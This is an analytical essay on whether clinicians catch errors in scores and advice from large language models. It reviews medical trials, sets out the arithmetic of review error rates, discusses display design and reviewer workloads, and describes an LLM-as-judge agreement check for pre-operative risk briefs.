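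In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result. They randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups and asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 cases. The first group had no AI. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little else, the third saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, and the fourth saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those in the second group.

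Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the model's errors. Their figures for wrong diagnoses give little support to this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. With the bare diagnosis they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the few accompanying words were correct. (The ranked list did worst. When its first entry was wrong, radiologists gave that entry as their own answer in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases.)

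Part of the benefit came from GPT-4's own accuracy, since it was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. The advantage was no longer significant among only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though this restriction also removed cases where the AI's help mattered most. Only four of the step-by-step diagnoses were wrong, so the study provides little evidence about whether reasons help clinicians reject errors, and better evidence that they help clinicians accept correct output.

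### Changing the scoring rules

A reason for one score doesn't help a clinician correct the next one. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that lets users inspect and change the rules for a whole set of scores. The paper's main example is a simulated mass-casualty incident, in which 4 marks the most severe injuries. GPT-4.1 and clinicians both gave a 4 to a six-year-old girl who had no pulse and wasn't breathing. GPT-4.1 also gave a 4 to a child who was bleeding from the ears but had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians gave that child a 2. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone whether the model ignored the second child's breathing rate or gave too much weight to the bleeding.

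In Attune, a model compares patients in pairs, decides which is the more severe or calls a tie, and gives reasons. Software then looks for the set of scores that contradicts the fewest comparisons. If patient A came out as more severe than patient B, the software aims for

score(A) ≥ score(B) + 1

and a tie means that both should get the same score. Breaking a tie counts twice as heavily as breaking a win. The model also merges its reasons into a list of criteria, such as unresponsiveness. Finally, the software finds combinations of criteria that are common at one score and rare at the others, and displays them as rules.

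In Attune, a user can drag a patient to another score, add or delete a criterion, or rewrite a rule, and the software then rescores every patient. The rules Attune derives only summarise existing scores, but a rule a user has edited sets the score of every patient who matches it, though a model still decides who matches. Chopra and colleagues themselves call the model's reasons post-hoc rationalisations and warn against reading the derived criteria and rules as causes.

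On 86 simulated patients, Attune matched the clinicians' score exactly 60% of the time before any correction, compared with 36% for an ordinary prompt. When both methods received the written triage rules, Attune rose to 86% and the ordinary prompt to 78%, so having good rules accounted for much of the accuracy.

The user study is much weaker evidence. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each, with no comparison group. On average, they rated both the quality of the scoring and their sense of control 4.0 out of 5. An emergency surgeon added age as a criterion because blood loss is more dangerous in children, and also wanted rules that depend on context, since altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. Chopra and colleagues leave measuring trust and overreliance to future work. Some of the trust they observed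 came rather easily, as when participants added a criterion, saw that no record met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's own list of criteria was complete.

Scoring by comparison also makes each score depend on the rest of the batch. That suits a queue of patients, but the same safety plan could score lower among excellent plans than among poor ones.

### The passage behind the score

Showing the passage behind a score gives the clinician something to check that the model didn't write. For safety plans, it would also expose errors in how the text was split. When a plan's entries aren't numbered, the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater treats each line as a separate entry, so a warning sign that runs over two lines can reach the model as two fragments. A clinician who sees half of her sentence next to a score of 1 would quickly recognize that the entry had been split.

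But a passage can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians with CORA, which answers dermatology questions and shows the guideline or textbook passages it used. The physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw CORA's answers, judged whether each passage supported the answer it came with, and decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

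In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one passage supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive passages at random. The physicians also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they had already accepted the answer. Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians mistook passages on the right subject for passages that prove the answer, and they suggest testing displays that distinguish the two.

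Low scores are also hard to check because they are often given for omissions. No quotation can show that a discharge summary leaves out a change of medication, so the reader has to search the whole summary to confirm the omission.

### How certain the score is

A designer could ask the model how confident it is and display the answer, but that answer is also generated text, and "90% sure" is informative only if trained raters agree with about 90% of the scores that carry it. Testing the scores alone doesn't show whether this is true, so a hospital would also have to group the scores by stated confidence, have raters score the same items without seeing the model's output, and measure how often they agree with the model in each group. It should check low scores separately, since a model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about its rarer scores.

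Agreement between repeated runs is another possible measure, but a model can make the same mistake every time. A measured error rate is more reliable but, like a recalibrated score, it is the same for every case scored 1.

A seemingly cautious alternative is to hide doubtful output, which Jabbour and colleagues tested in 2025 with 259 clinicians and a conventional prediction model instead of an LLM. Each clinician first treated three hypothetical patients without AI, then six more with predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One randomly chosen group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table gives the results for the conditions where the prediction was wrong or withheld.

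| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. They had ticked a box to confirm that a withheld prediction wasn't evidence for or against the condition, yet Jabbour and colleagues think some may have read it as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The experiment also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, which no real system could do. If a safety plan tool left doubtful entries unscored, clinicians might likewise take a missing score for a pass, even with a note to read the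 entry.

### Before or after the clinician has judged

Clinicians who commit to their own judgement before seeing a score can compare the two. But they may then defend a poor first impression, and the score comes too late to help them form a better one.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared consulting an AI before and after recording one's own answers, in a randomised trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. On difficult diagnostic cases, physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average and those who consulted it second scored 82%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second group's initial answers, produced with their usual resources, scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

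The trial provides little evidence about wrong output, because the AI was usually right. Other evidence suggests that making a judgment before seeing the AI's output is not enough protection against its errors. Chanda and colleagues had every physician answer first, and the physicians still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. In Kenyan clinics, 67 of an LLM tool's 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*.

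A second opinion also loses its independence if the model sees the first one. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it often built on that answer anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports simulations in which a model received the case alone, with an expert's assessment or with a poor one. The clinician's input could make the model's recommendations better or worse. A scoring tool should therefore receive the record without the clinician's own rating.

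A supervisor could rate an entry in a safety plan before the software shows the model's score. The clinician who wrote the plan, however, presumably thought the entry was good enough when she typed it.

### Who else sees it

A patient and clinician write a safety plan together, so the patient may see the score on the clinician's screen. A low score next to the patient's words could easily seem like a judgement of the patient. Showing the score only after the session avoids this, but then they can't use it to revise the entry together.

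Showing a clinician's scores to a supervisor can lead to useful coaching, but it also gives the clinician a reason to write for the rubric, for example by adding details the patient never mentioned. If the score goes into the health record, colleagues may mistake it for a rating of the patient's risk. Anyone who can see a score should also see what it measures and whether the clinician has disputed it.

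### One low score, shown badly and well

Suppose a patient says she withdraws from her children before a crisis. The clinician types "I go quiet around my kids" as the second warning sign, and the model gives it a 1 on the three-level scale, where 2 is the top score. Both displays in the table show this score.

| | Shown badly | Shown well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | "Safety plan: 11/18", in red | "Warning sign 2: 1 out of 2", in black |
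| Meaning | None given | "Rates how specific the wording is. Does not rate the patient's risk." |
| Passage | None | "I go quiet around my kids" |
| Criterion | None | "A 2 needs some specific detail, such as 'Don't want to talk to anyone'." |
| Known error rate | None | "In testing, trained raters gave a higher score to 51% of entries that the model scored 1." |
| Buttons | "Improve plan" | "Edit", "Keep wording" and "Dispute score" |

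The red total doesn't show the clinician which entry lost points, so she may rewrite one that was fine. In the second display, she can see that her patient's words are at least as specific as the example for a 2, so the 1 is probably too low. She can keep the wording and dispute the score without interrupting the session for long.

The second display also has weaknesses. Quoting an entry and a criterion could make a wrong score look better founded, much as the passages seem to have done for CORA. The error rate comes from plans written in New York, so a clinic elsewhere would need to measure its own. Reading nine entries in this format takes time. Showing only the low scores would be faster, but clinicians would miss scores that are wrongly high.

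## Do clinicians catch wrong scores?

Even with a well-designed screen, clinicians still have to decide whether a score is right. Hospitals rely on them to correct the model's errors, but clinicians can also add errors by changing scores that were right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a share e of a model's scores is wrong. Reviewers correct a share d of the wrong scores and wrongly change a share f of the right ones. The share of scores that are wrong after review is then

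error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part is the errors the reviewers missed, and the second is the errors they introduced.

The value of e can vary a lot within one tool. Trained coders disagreed with 49% of the Safety Plan Fidelity Rater's low scores for warning signs, but with only about 5% of its top scores (22 of 477). The table applies the formula to both rates. The values of d and f are illustrative because Donnelly and colleagues tested the model's scores, not people's review of them.

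| | Low scores | Top scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong before review (e) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Share of wrong scores that reviewers correct (d) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of right scores that reviewers wrongly change (f) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Wrong after review | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Out of 1,000 top scores, 50 would be wrong. Reviewers would correct 20 of those and miss 30, but they would also wrongly change 38 of the 950 right scores, raising the number of errors from 50 to 68. They wrongly change a smaller share of right scores than the reviewers of low scores do, but they still add errors overall because so many more of the top scores are right to begin with.

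Review reduces the error rate only if

d / f > (1 − e) / e

For the low scores, the right-hand side is about 1, so a reviewer helps if she is even slightly more likely to change a wrong score than a right one. For the top scores it is 19, so she helps only if she is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong score as a right one. She can't do that if she changes more than about 5% of the right scores, even if she catches every error.

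The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but in triage they rarely are. Finding one patient whom the model wrongly scored as safe to wait may justify several unnecessary upgrades. With the values in the right-hand column, review would still be worthwhile if each correction prevented about twice as much harm as was caused by each correct score that reviewers spoiled.

### Better than the clinician or better than the tool?

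Most trials of AI advice test whether clinicians do better with the AI than without it. But someone who wants clinicians to oversee an AI needs to know whether their review improves its output. The answers to these two questions can be opposite, even in the same data.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians used the question-answering system CORA, correcting 110 of their wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. CORA clearly helped them, but the published counts imply that it was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians were right in only 82.6% with its help.

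We can apply the formula to the physicians as if they were CORA's reviewers. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, so d was 34%. It was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so f was 10%. This "review" therefore raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%.

This comparison favours CORA because the study used exam questions with one agreed answer and all the relevant facts in the text. In a clinic, the physician can also examine the patient. The physicians in the study were answering the questions themselves, and someone whose only task is to look for errors might behave differently.

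Other trials have found a similar pattern. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to GPT-4 with physicians who used conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a second trial that *AI Consilium* describes, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

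Reports of how often AI advice misleads people can also be falsely reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a pathology model (not an LLM) in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 observations (0.6%). Only 12 observations (0.2%) met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. Both percentages are shares of all observations, including those where the model was right. If the model had been wrong in 1% of observations, for example, 0.2% would mean that one in five of its errors had misled a pathologist.

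### Red alerts in Kenyan clinics

The largest body of evidence from real consultations comes from Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. It sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returns advice.

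In the tool's first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a sample of 1,500 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the tool's most detailed advice. Physicians assessed 1,469 of them, excluding 30 used to train the reviewers and one routine follow-up visit. They found safety concerns in the clinician's first notes in 547 cases (37%) and potentially harmful advice from the LLM in 115 (7.8%).

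Clinicians followed the harmful advice fully in 25 of those 115 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48 (42%). But in 362 cases they continued with a risky plan although the LLM had given helpful guidance.

Clinicians in the study adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. That contrast is weaker than it looks, because when the researchers audited the cases with major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement and that most involved omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician who then kept her plan would count as having adopted harmful advice, even though the mistake she missed was her own. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

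(The first version also had an option called "How's my documentation?", which rated the clinician's notes. The review did not cover it, so it provides no evidence on how clinicians responded to those ratings.)

The second version automatically scored every consultation green, yellow or red, with red meaning a low score for the clinician's work. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a cluster-randomised trial of this version, in which researchers randomised each clinical officer's patients as a group. Randomising patients individually would have forced clinicians to switch between having the AI and not having it, and they might have applied what they had learned from it to patients in the comparison group.

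Between April and July 2025, 52 clinical officers worked with AI Consult and 51 without it, and they saw 9,691 enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The uneven spread of the two groups across clinics helps explain why the direction changed. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but 9% of those in the other group. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it can't rule out a smaller benefit. Their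 estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Experts rated 2,000 of the records, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the notes and the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. But clinicians could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so the ratings may partly reflect the quality of the LLM's writing.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses to them.

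| Step | Result for 1,000 red alerts |
| --- | --- |
| Quality of the advice | 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, 11 unsafe and inappropriate |
| Clinician's response | 195 followed fully, 573 followed partly, 232 not followed |
| Experts' verdict on the response | 284 justified, 716 not justified |

These totals don't show which responses went with which advice, but they do imply that in at least 439 of the 1,000 alerts, a clinician declined some or all of the sound advice without a justification the experts accepted. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, the advice was neutral or worse in 82, and the experts considered the response justified in 284. Even if these groups didn't overlap, they would account for only 561 alerts, leaving 439. At most 42 clinicians can have followed unsafe advice. Clinicians therefore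 disregarded good advice much more often than they followed unsafe advice, although the usual worry about human oversight is that they will accept whatever the machine produces.

The experts rated the advice but not the colour, so the share of red alerts that were false lows is unknown. The trial also compared clinicians with and without the tool, so it can't show how much the clinicians' review contributed to the tool's safety.

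### Trials with planted errors

Researchers often measure how well people catch errors by planting some. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were wrong in three of the six cases.

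Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Only half of the second group's cases came with a flawed recommendation, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if the errors did not affect performance on the others. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among those who read the flawed advice.

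The researchers attribute the difference to automation bias, but the trial had no group that worked without AI. Physicians who recognised and ignored a flawed recommendation would still lack the help that the other group got from correct ones, so some of the 14 points probably reflect the absence of good advice. Other experiments suggest that bad advice also directly harms accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which incorrect recommendations lowered healthcare professionals' accuracy below their baseline.

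A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to help physicians spot the errors. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs from different families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

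The traffic light is itself an LLM score, with a low score marking AI output as unreliable, and here such scores seem to have made clinicians better reviewers. But the group also saw the benchmark figure, which may explain some of the improvement. Errors that researchers plant may also be easier for other LLMs to detect than errors LLMs make naturally. And if the three LLMs shared a mistake, as the members of Rouillard and colleagues' jury often did, a green light would appear next to a wrong recommendation and give the physician another reason to accept it.

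Written cases also leave out much of what happens in a consultation. Most randomised trials of LLM advice have used them, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real care. In that trial, software did little better than chance at telling the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The researchers take this as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. But the result would be the same if physicians had never looked at the assessments, and a few copied errors would hardly affect such a test.

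### When the outcomes contradict the label

A clinician who accepts a wrong score might still learn from what happens next. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each group.

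The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, it worked equally well for both groups, and in the second, it didn't work at all.

| | Effective drug | Useless drug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
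| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating (0 to 100) | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 70 | 68 |
| Average rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51 | 47 |

The physicians treated the two groups differently and continued to believe that the drug worked better for the group the AI had favoured. In the second experiment, they also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought this one was made a significant difference. The researchers did not measure either factor in the second.

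Part of the explanation may be that physicians who follow a label see less evidence against it. To find out whether a drug works, they have to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, compared with about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients. Physicians overrated the drug in the "highly sensitive" group, but their average rating for the "less sensitive" group was almost exactly right. Similarly, a low urgency score could lead emergency department staff to order fewer tests for a patient, making them less likely to find an illness that would prove the score wrong.

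The experiments were quite unlike clinical practice. The physicians had no medical history or previous experience to guide them, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, since doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. They argue that the recoveries should still have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. That seems right, particularly for the second experiment, where untreated patients recovered just as often as treated ones.

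### Why reviewers miss errors

One cause is anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later judgements towards it. It may explain why wrong categories misled even experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder effect in an experiment where medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with advice from a conventional AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate from one side of a 25% threshold to the other. They were right to do so 29 times and wrong 38 times. (The sample had shrunk during data cleaning, so the researchers offer these as descriptive figures only.)

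A score can anchor a reviewer even when she uses her own judgement. A supervisor who sees a score of 1 next to "I go quiet around my kids" may read the entry looking for missing detail. Most short entries lack some detail, so she will probably conclude that the score was fair.

Checking also takes effort, and people defer to software more often when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A supervisor can reread a warning sign in seconds, but may have to compare two drug lists to check whether a discharge summary omits a medication change.

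Clinicians may also let a wrong score stand because overriding it takes more effort. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she overrides the tool, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. She also risks liability if the tool turns out to be right. She doesn't have to defend accepting the flag in this way, even though it may lead to an unnecessary procedure.

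Effort may also explain why the results from Pakistan and Kenya seem to point in opposite directions. The most common mistake in each place may have been the one that took the least effort. A physician with a written case and a ready-made diagnosis saves work by accepting the diagnosis, while a clinical officer with a red alert saves work by ignoring it, because acting on it means going back over the consultation.

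Rare errors are probably harder to catch than frequent ones. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed automated systems in aviation, medicine and the military, and explained both complacency and automation bias by how people allocate their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A supervisor who reviews the safety plan rater's top scores would read about 20 good entries for every weak one, so close reading would rarely turn up an error. If attention fades as a result, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the tool improves.

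That is still a prediction, because none of the trials compared rare errors with frequent ones. The planted errors were also far more common than one would hope for in practice. They affected half the cases in the two ChatGPT trials and 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the Dratsch experiment, whereas reviewers in Kenya found harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. Physicians who see several bad recommendations in an hour may become suspicious, so these trials could overstate how well people catch errors in daily work.

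There is less evidence on fatigue, and the closest available evidence is on time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure, but when they did so under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. Physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes for each written case, while the median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, including the time with the patient. The Kenyan researchers found no sign that the tool's effect on treatment failure depended on when the consultation took place, but with only 196 failures in total, they could easily have missed a difference.

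### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues call the clinician in the loop "a flawed solution for AI oversight", although the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it. They object mainly that this relies on clinicians who are already short of time and attention. Those clinicians would have to care for their patients while also reliably finding errors in systems whose workings they can't inspect. If they can't find those errors, developers have merely passed responsibility for safety on to them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality also warns that people don't always review AI output effectively and consistently.

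Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla go further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*. They argue that AI working alone is likely to become better than physicians at the cognitive parts of medicine, and that physicians who oversee it may make care worse. Their central claim, as quoted in *Medical Economics*, is that AI alone outperforms a human-AI team wherever it consistently outperforms humans working alone.

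The CORA figures fit this claim, since CORA was more accurate than the physicians whether or not they had its help. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on tests of complex medical reasoning, AI systems alone can beat humans who use the same systems, but adds that these tests don't capture the breadth and depth of clinical practice.

Defenders of physician oversight often argue from the nature of care. Such arguments may give a good reason to keep physicians involved, but they don't show that physicians catch errors. For example, John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because medicine is about delivering care to people. He doubts that anyone with chest pain wants an LLM to treat them in an emergency room.

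Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, also urges caution about the *JAMA* essay, but his reason is medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. The Kenyan trial supports this caution. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and treatment plans, but the researchers could not show that these clinicians' patients did better. Similarly, an AI that outperforms physicians on written cases might not produce a demonstrable benefit for patients.

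Emanuel and Khosla's claim also should not be treated as a general rule, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the model can still improve its output if she steps in only when she is probably right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and a reviewer changes only 15, correcting 10 wrong scores and making 5 correct ones wrong. She misses 40 of the original errors, but the total still falls from 50 to 45. A reviewer who rescored everything might catch more of the original errors but introduce enough new ones to leave the total higher.

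The case for review is therefore strongest when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't. The first version of AI Consult read "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision", when it meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. A clinician who works there can correct such errors with little risk of being wrong herself. The clinician who wrote a safety plan has a similar advantage, because she heard what the patient meant by "I go quiet around my kids".

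Review also works better when wrong scores are common among those under review and quick to check. Both are true of the safety plan rater's low scores for warning signs, so almost any attentive reviewer would reduce errors there. A supervisor who reviewed all of its top scores, however, could easily do more harm than good. A warning signal like the one in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial might direct her to the doubtful ones, provided the hospital had tested the signal on the model's natural errors.

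To find out whether its reviewers help, a hospital can ask trained raters to compare the model's score with the reviewer's in a sample of cases where the reviewer changed it, without telling them which is which. This doesn't require estimating d and f. If the raters prefer the model's score more often, review is adding errors. The hospital might still keep review if the corrections prevent more harm than the new errors cause.

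Triage meets some of these conditions but not others. The nurse can see that a patient is pale or short of breath, which may not be in the model's input, and catching one missed emergency can justify many unnecessary upgrades. But she works quickly, most of the suggested levels may be right, and a patient she wrongly moves down the queue could be seriously harmed.

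## Organising review: which scores, by whom and with how much time

A clinic first has to choose which scores reviewers read, because reviewing the wrong ones can leave a tool's error rate unchanged or even raise it. It then has to choose the reviewers, decide what they see and in what order, give them enough time, record what they find and act on the patterns. The workloads below are calculated from the safety plan rater's published error rates.

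### Choosing the scores

Suppose clinicians in a group of clinics write 1,000 warning signs with their patients in a month, across about 345 safety plans. At the study's rates, the model would give 382 of these entries a low score (0 or 1) and 618 the top score. Trained raters would have given the top score to about 187 of the 382 and rated about 28 of the 618 as weak.

The table assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes per entry to open the plan, read the entry in context, apply the rubric and record a reason. At two minutes per entry, reviewing the low scores would take 13 hours instead of 32, and at ten minutes it would take 64.

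| Scores reviewed | Entries | Hours | False lows the reviewer would see (of 187) | Undeserved top scores the reviewer would see (of 28) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 1,000 | 83 | 187 | 28 |
| Low scores only | 382 | 32 | 187 | 0 |
| Random sample of all scores | 100 | 8 | about 19 | about 3 |
| Random sample of top scores | 60 | 5 | 0 | about 3 |
| All low scores and 60 top scores | 442 | 37 | 187 | about 3 |

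Reviewing everything would take about half a full-time job, for one step of the plan, and would leave little reason to have the tool. Reviewing only low scores takes most of a working week each month and protects clinicians from undeserved criticism, but it doesn't help the patients who went home with one of the 28 weak entries that got a top score. Reviewing only the 0s, which look the most serious, would take less than three hours, but the reviewer would see only about 8 of the 187 false lows, because nearly all false lows are 1s.

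A random sample corrects few errors, but it is the only affordable way to find out about the scores nobody would otherwise check. About 4.6% of the top scores are undeserved, so the chance that a sample of 60 contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.046)^60 ≈ 0.94

The sample is therefore very likely to show that the problem exists, but it gives only a rough estimate of its size. If the reviewer finds 3 weak entries among the 60, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, or between 6 and 86 undeserved top scores that month. Pooling three months narrows the range, to between 2% and 9% if the reviewer finds 8 weak entries among 180.

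In triage, reviewers should start with the low scores, which mark patients as less urgent, and must check them while those patients are still waiting. A hospital that uses an LLM to score AI output should also sample the drafts that passed, where the more dangerous errors are.

### Sending disagreements to a person

About half of the rater's low scores are right, so reviewers would save time if software could send them only the doubtful ones. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines a design that uses disagreement between evaluators as one sign of doubt. Most of the team work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, and they developed their example with a specialist in critical care and anaesthesia.

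The example concerns bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug that can leave a patient's lungs indefinitely sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give extra oxygen during an operation, and in a patient who once had bleomycin this can cause lung scarring that is often fatal. The patient may have had the drug years earlier, and a mention of it can be hard to find in a long record.

In the York design, several LLM agents, each with instructions for one clinical role, prepare the risk assessment before an operation. A surgeon agent proposes the operation. An anaesthetist agent writes a brief on the risks and lists the specialists to consult. Each specialist agent writes its own brief, quoting the record word for word as evidence. Finally, an adjudicator, the LLM judge, compares the anaesthetist's brief with each specialist's and scores their agreement from 0 to 100.

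| Part of the score | Weight | What the adjudicator compares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 30% | How many of the specialist's risks the anaesthetist's brief also contains |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief respects a list of safety rules written in advance |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Whether the brief contradicts the evidence or is vague |
| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether both briefs rank the main risks alike |
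| Actionability | 10% | Whether both recommend the same monitoring and the same reasons to delay |

Like a total score for a safety plan, this weighted total can hide a dangerous omission. Suppose the anaesthetist's brief contains 8 of a specialist's 10 risks but omits one critical item, such as invasive monitoring for a patient with a weak heart. Coverage is then 0.8, and the rules cap the score for critical items at 0.4. With full marks for everything else, the total is 24 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 76, which counts as medium agreement. A second rule therefore caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a human whenever a major item is missed.

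This safeguard fails if both agents miss the same thing. If neither the anaesthetist's brief nor the specialist's mentions bleomycin, the two agree and the score can be high. The anaesthetist agent also chooses the specialists, so if it overlooks the bleomycin, it may not consult the respiratory agent, which is the most likely to find it.

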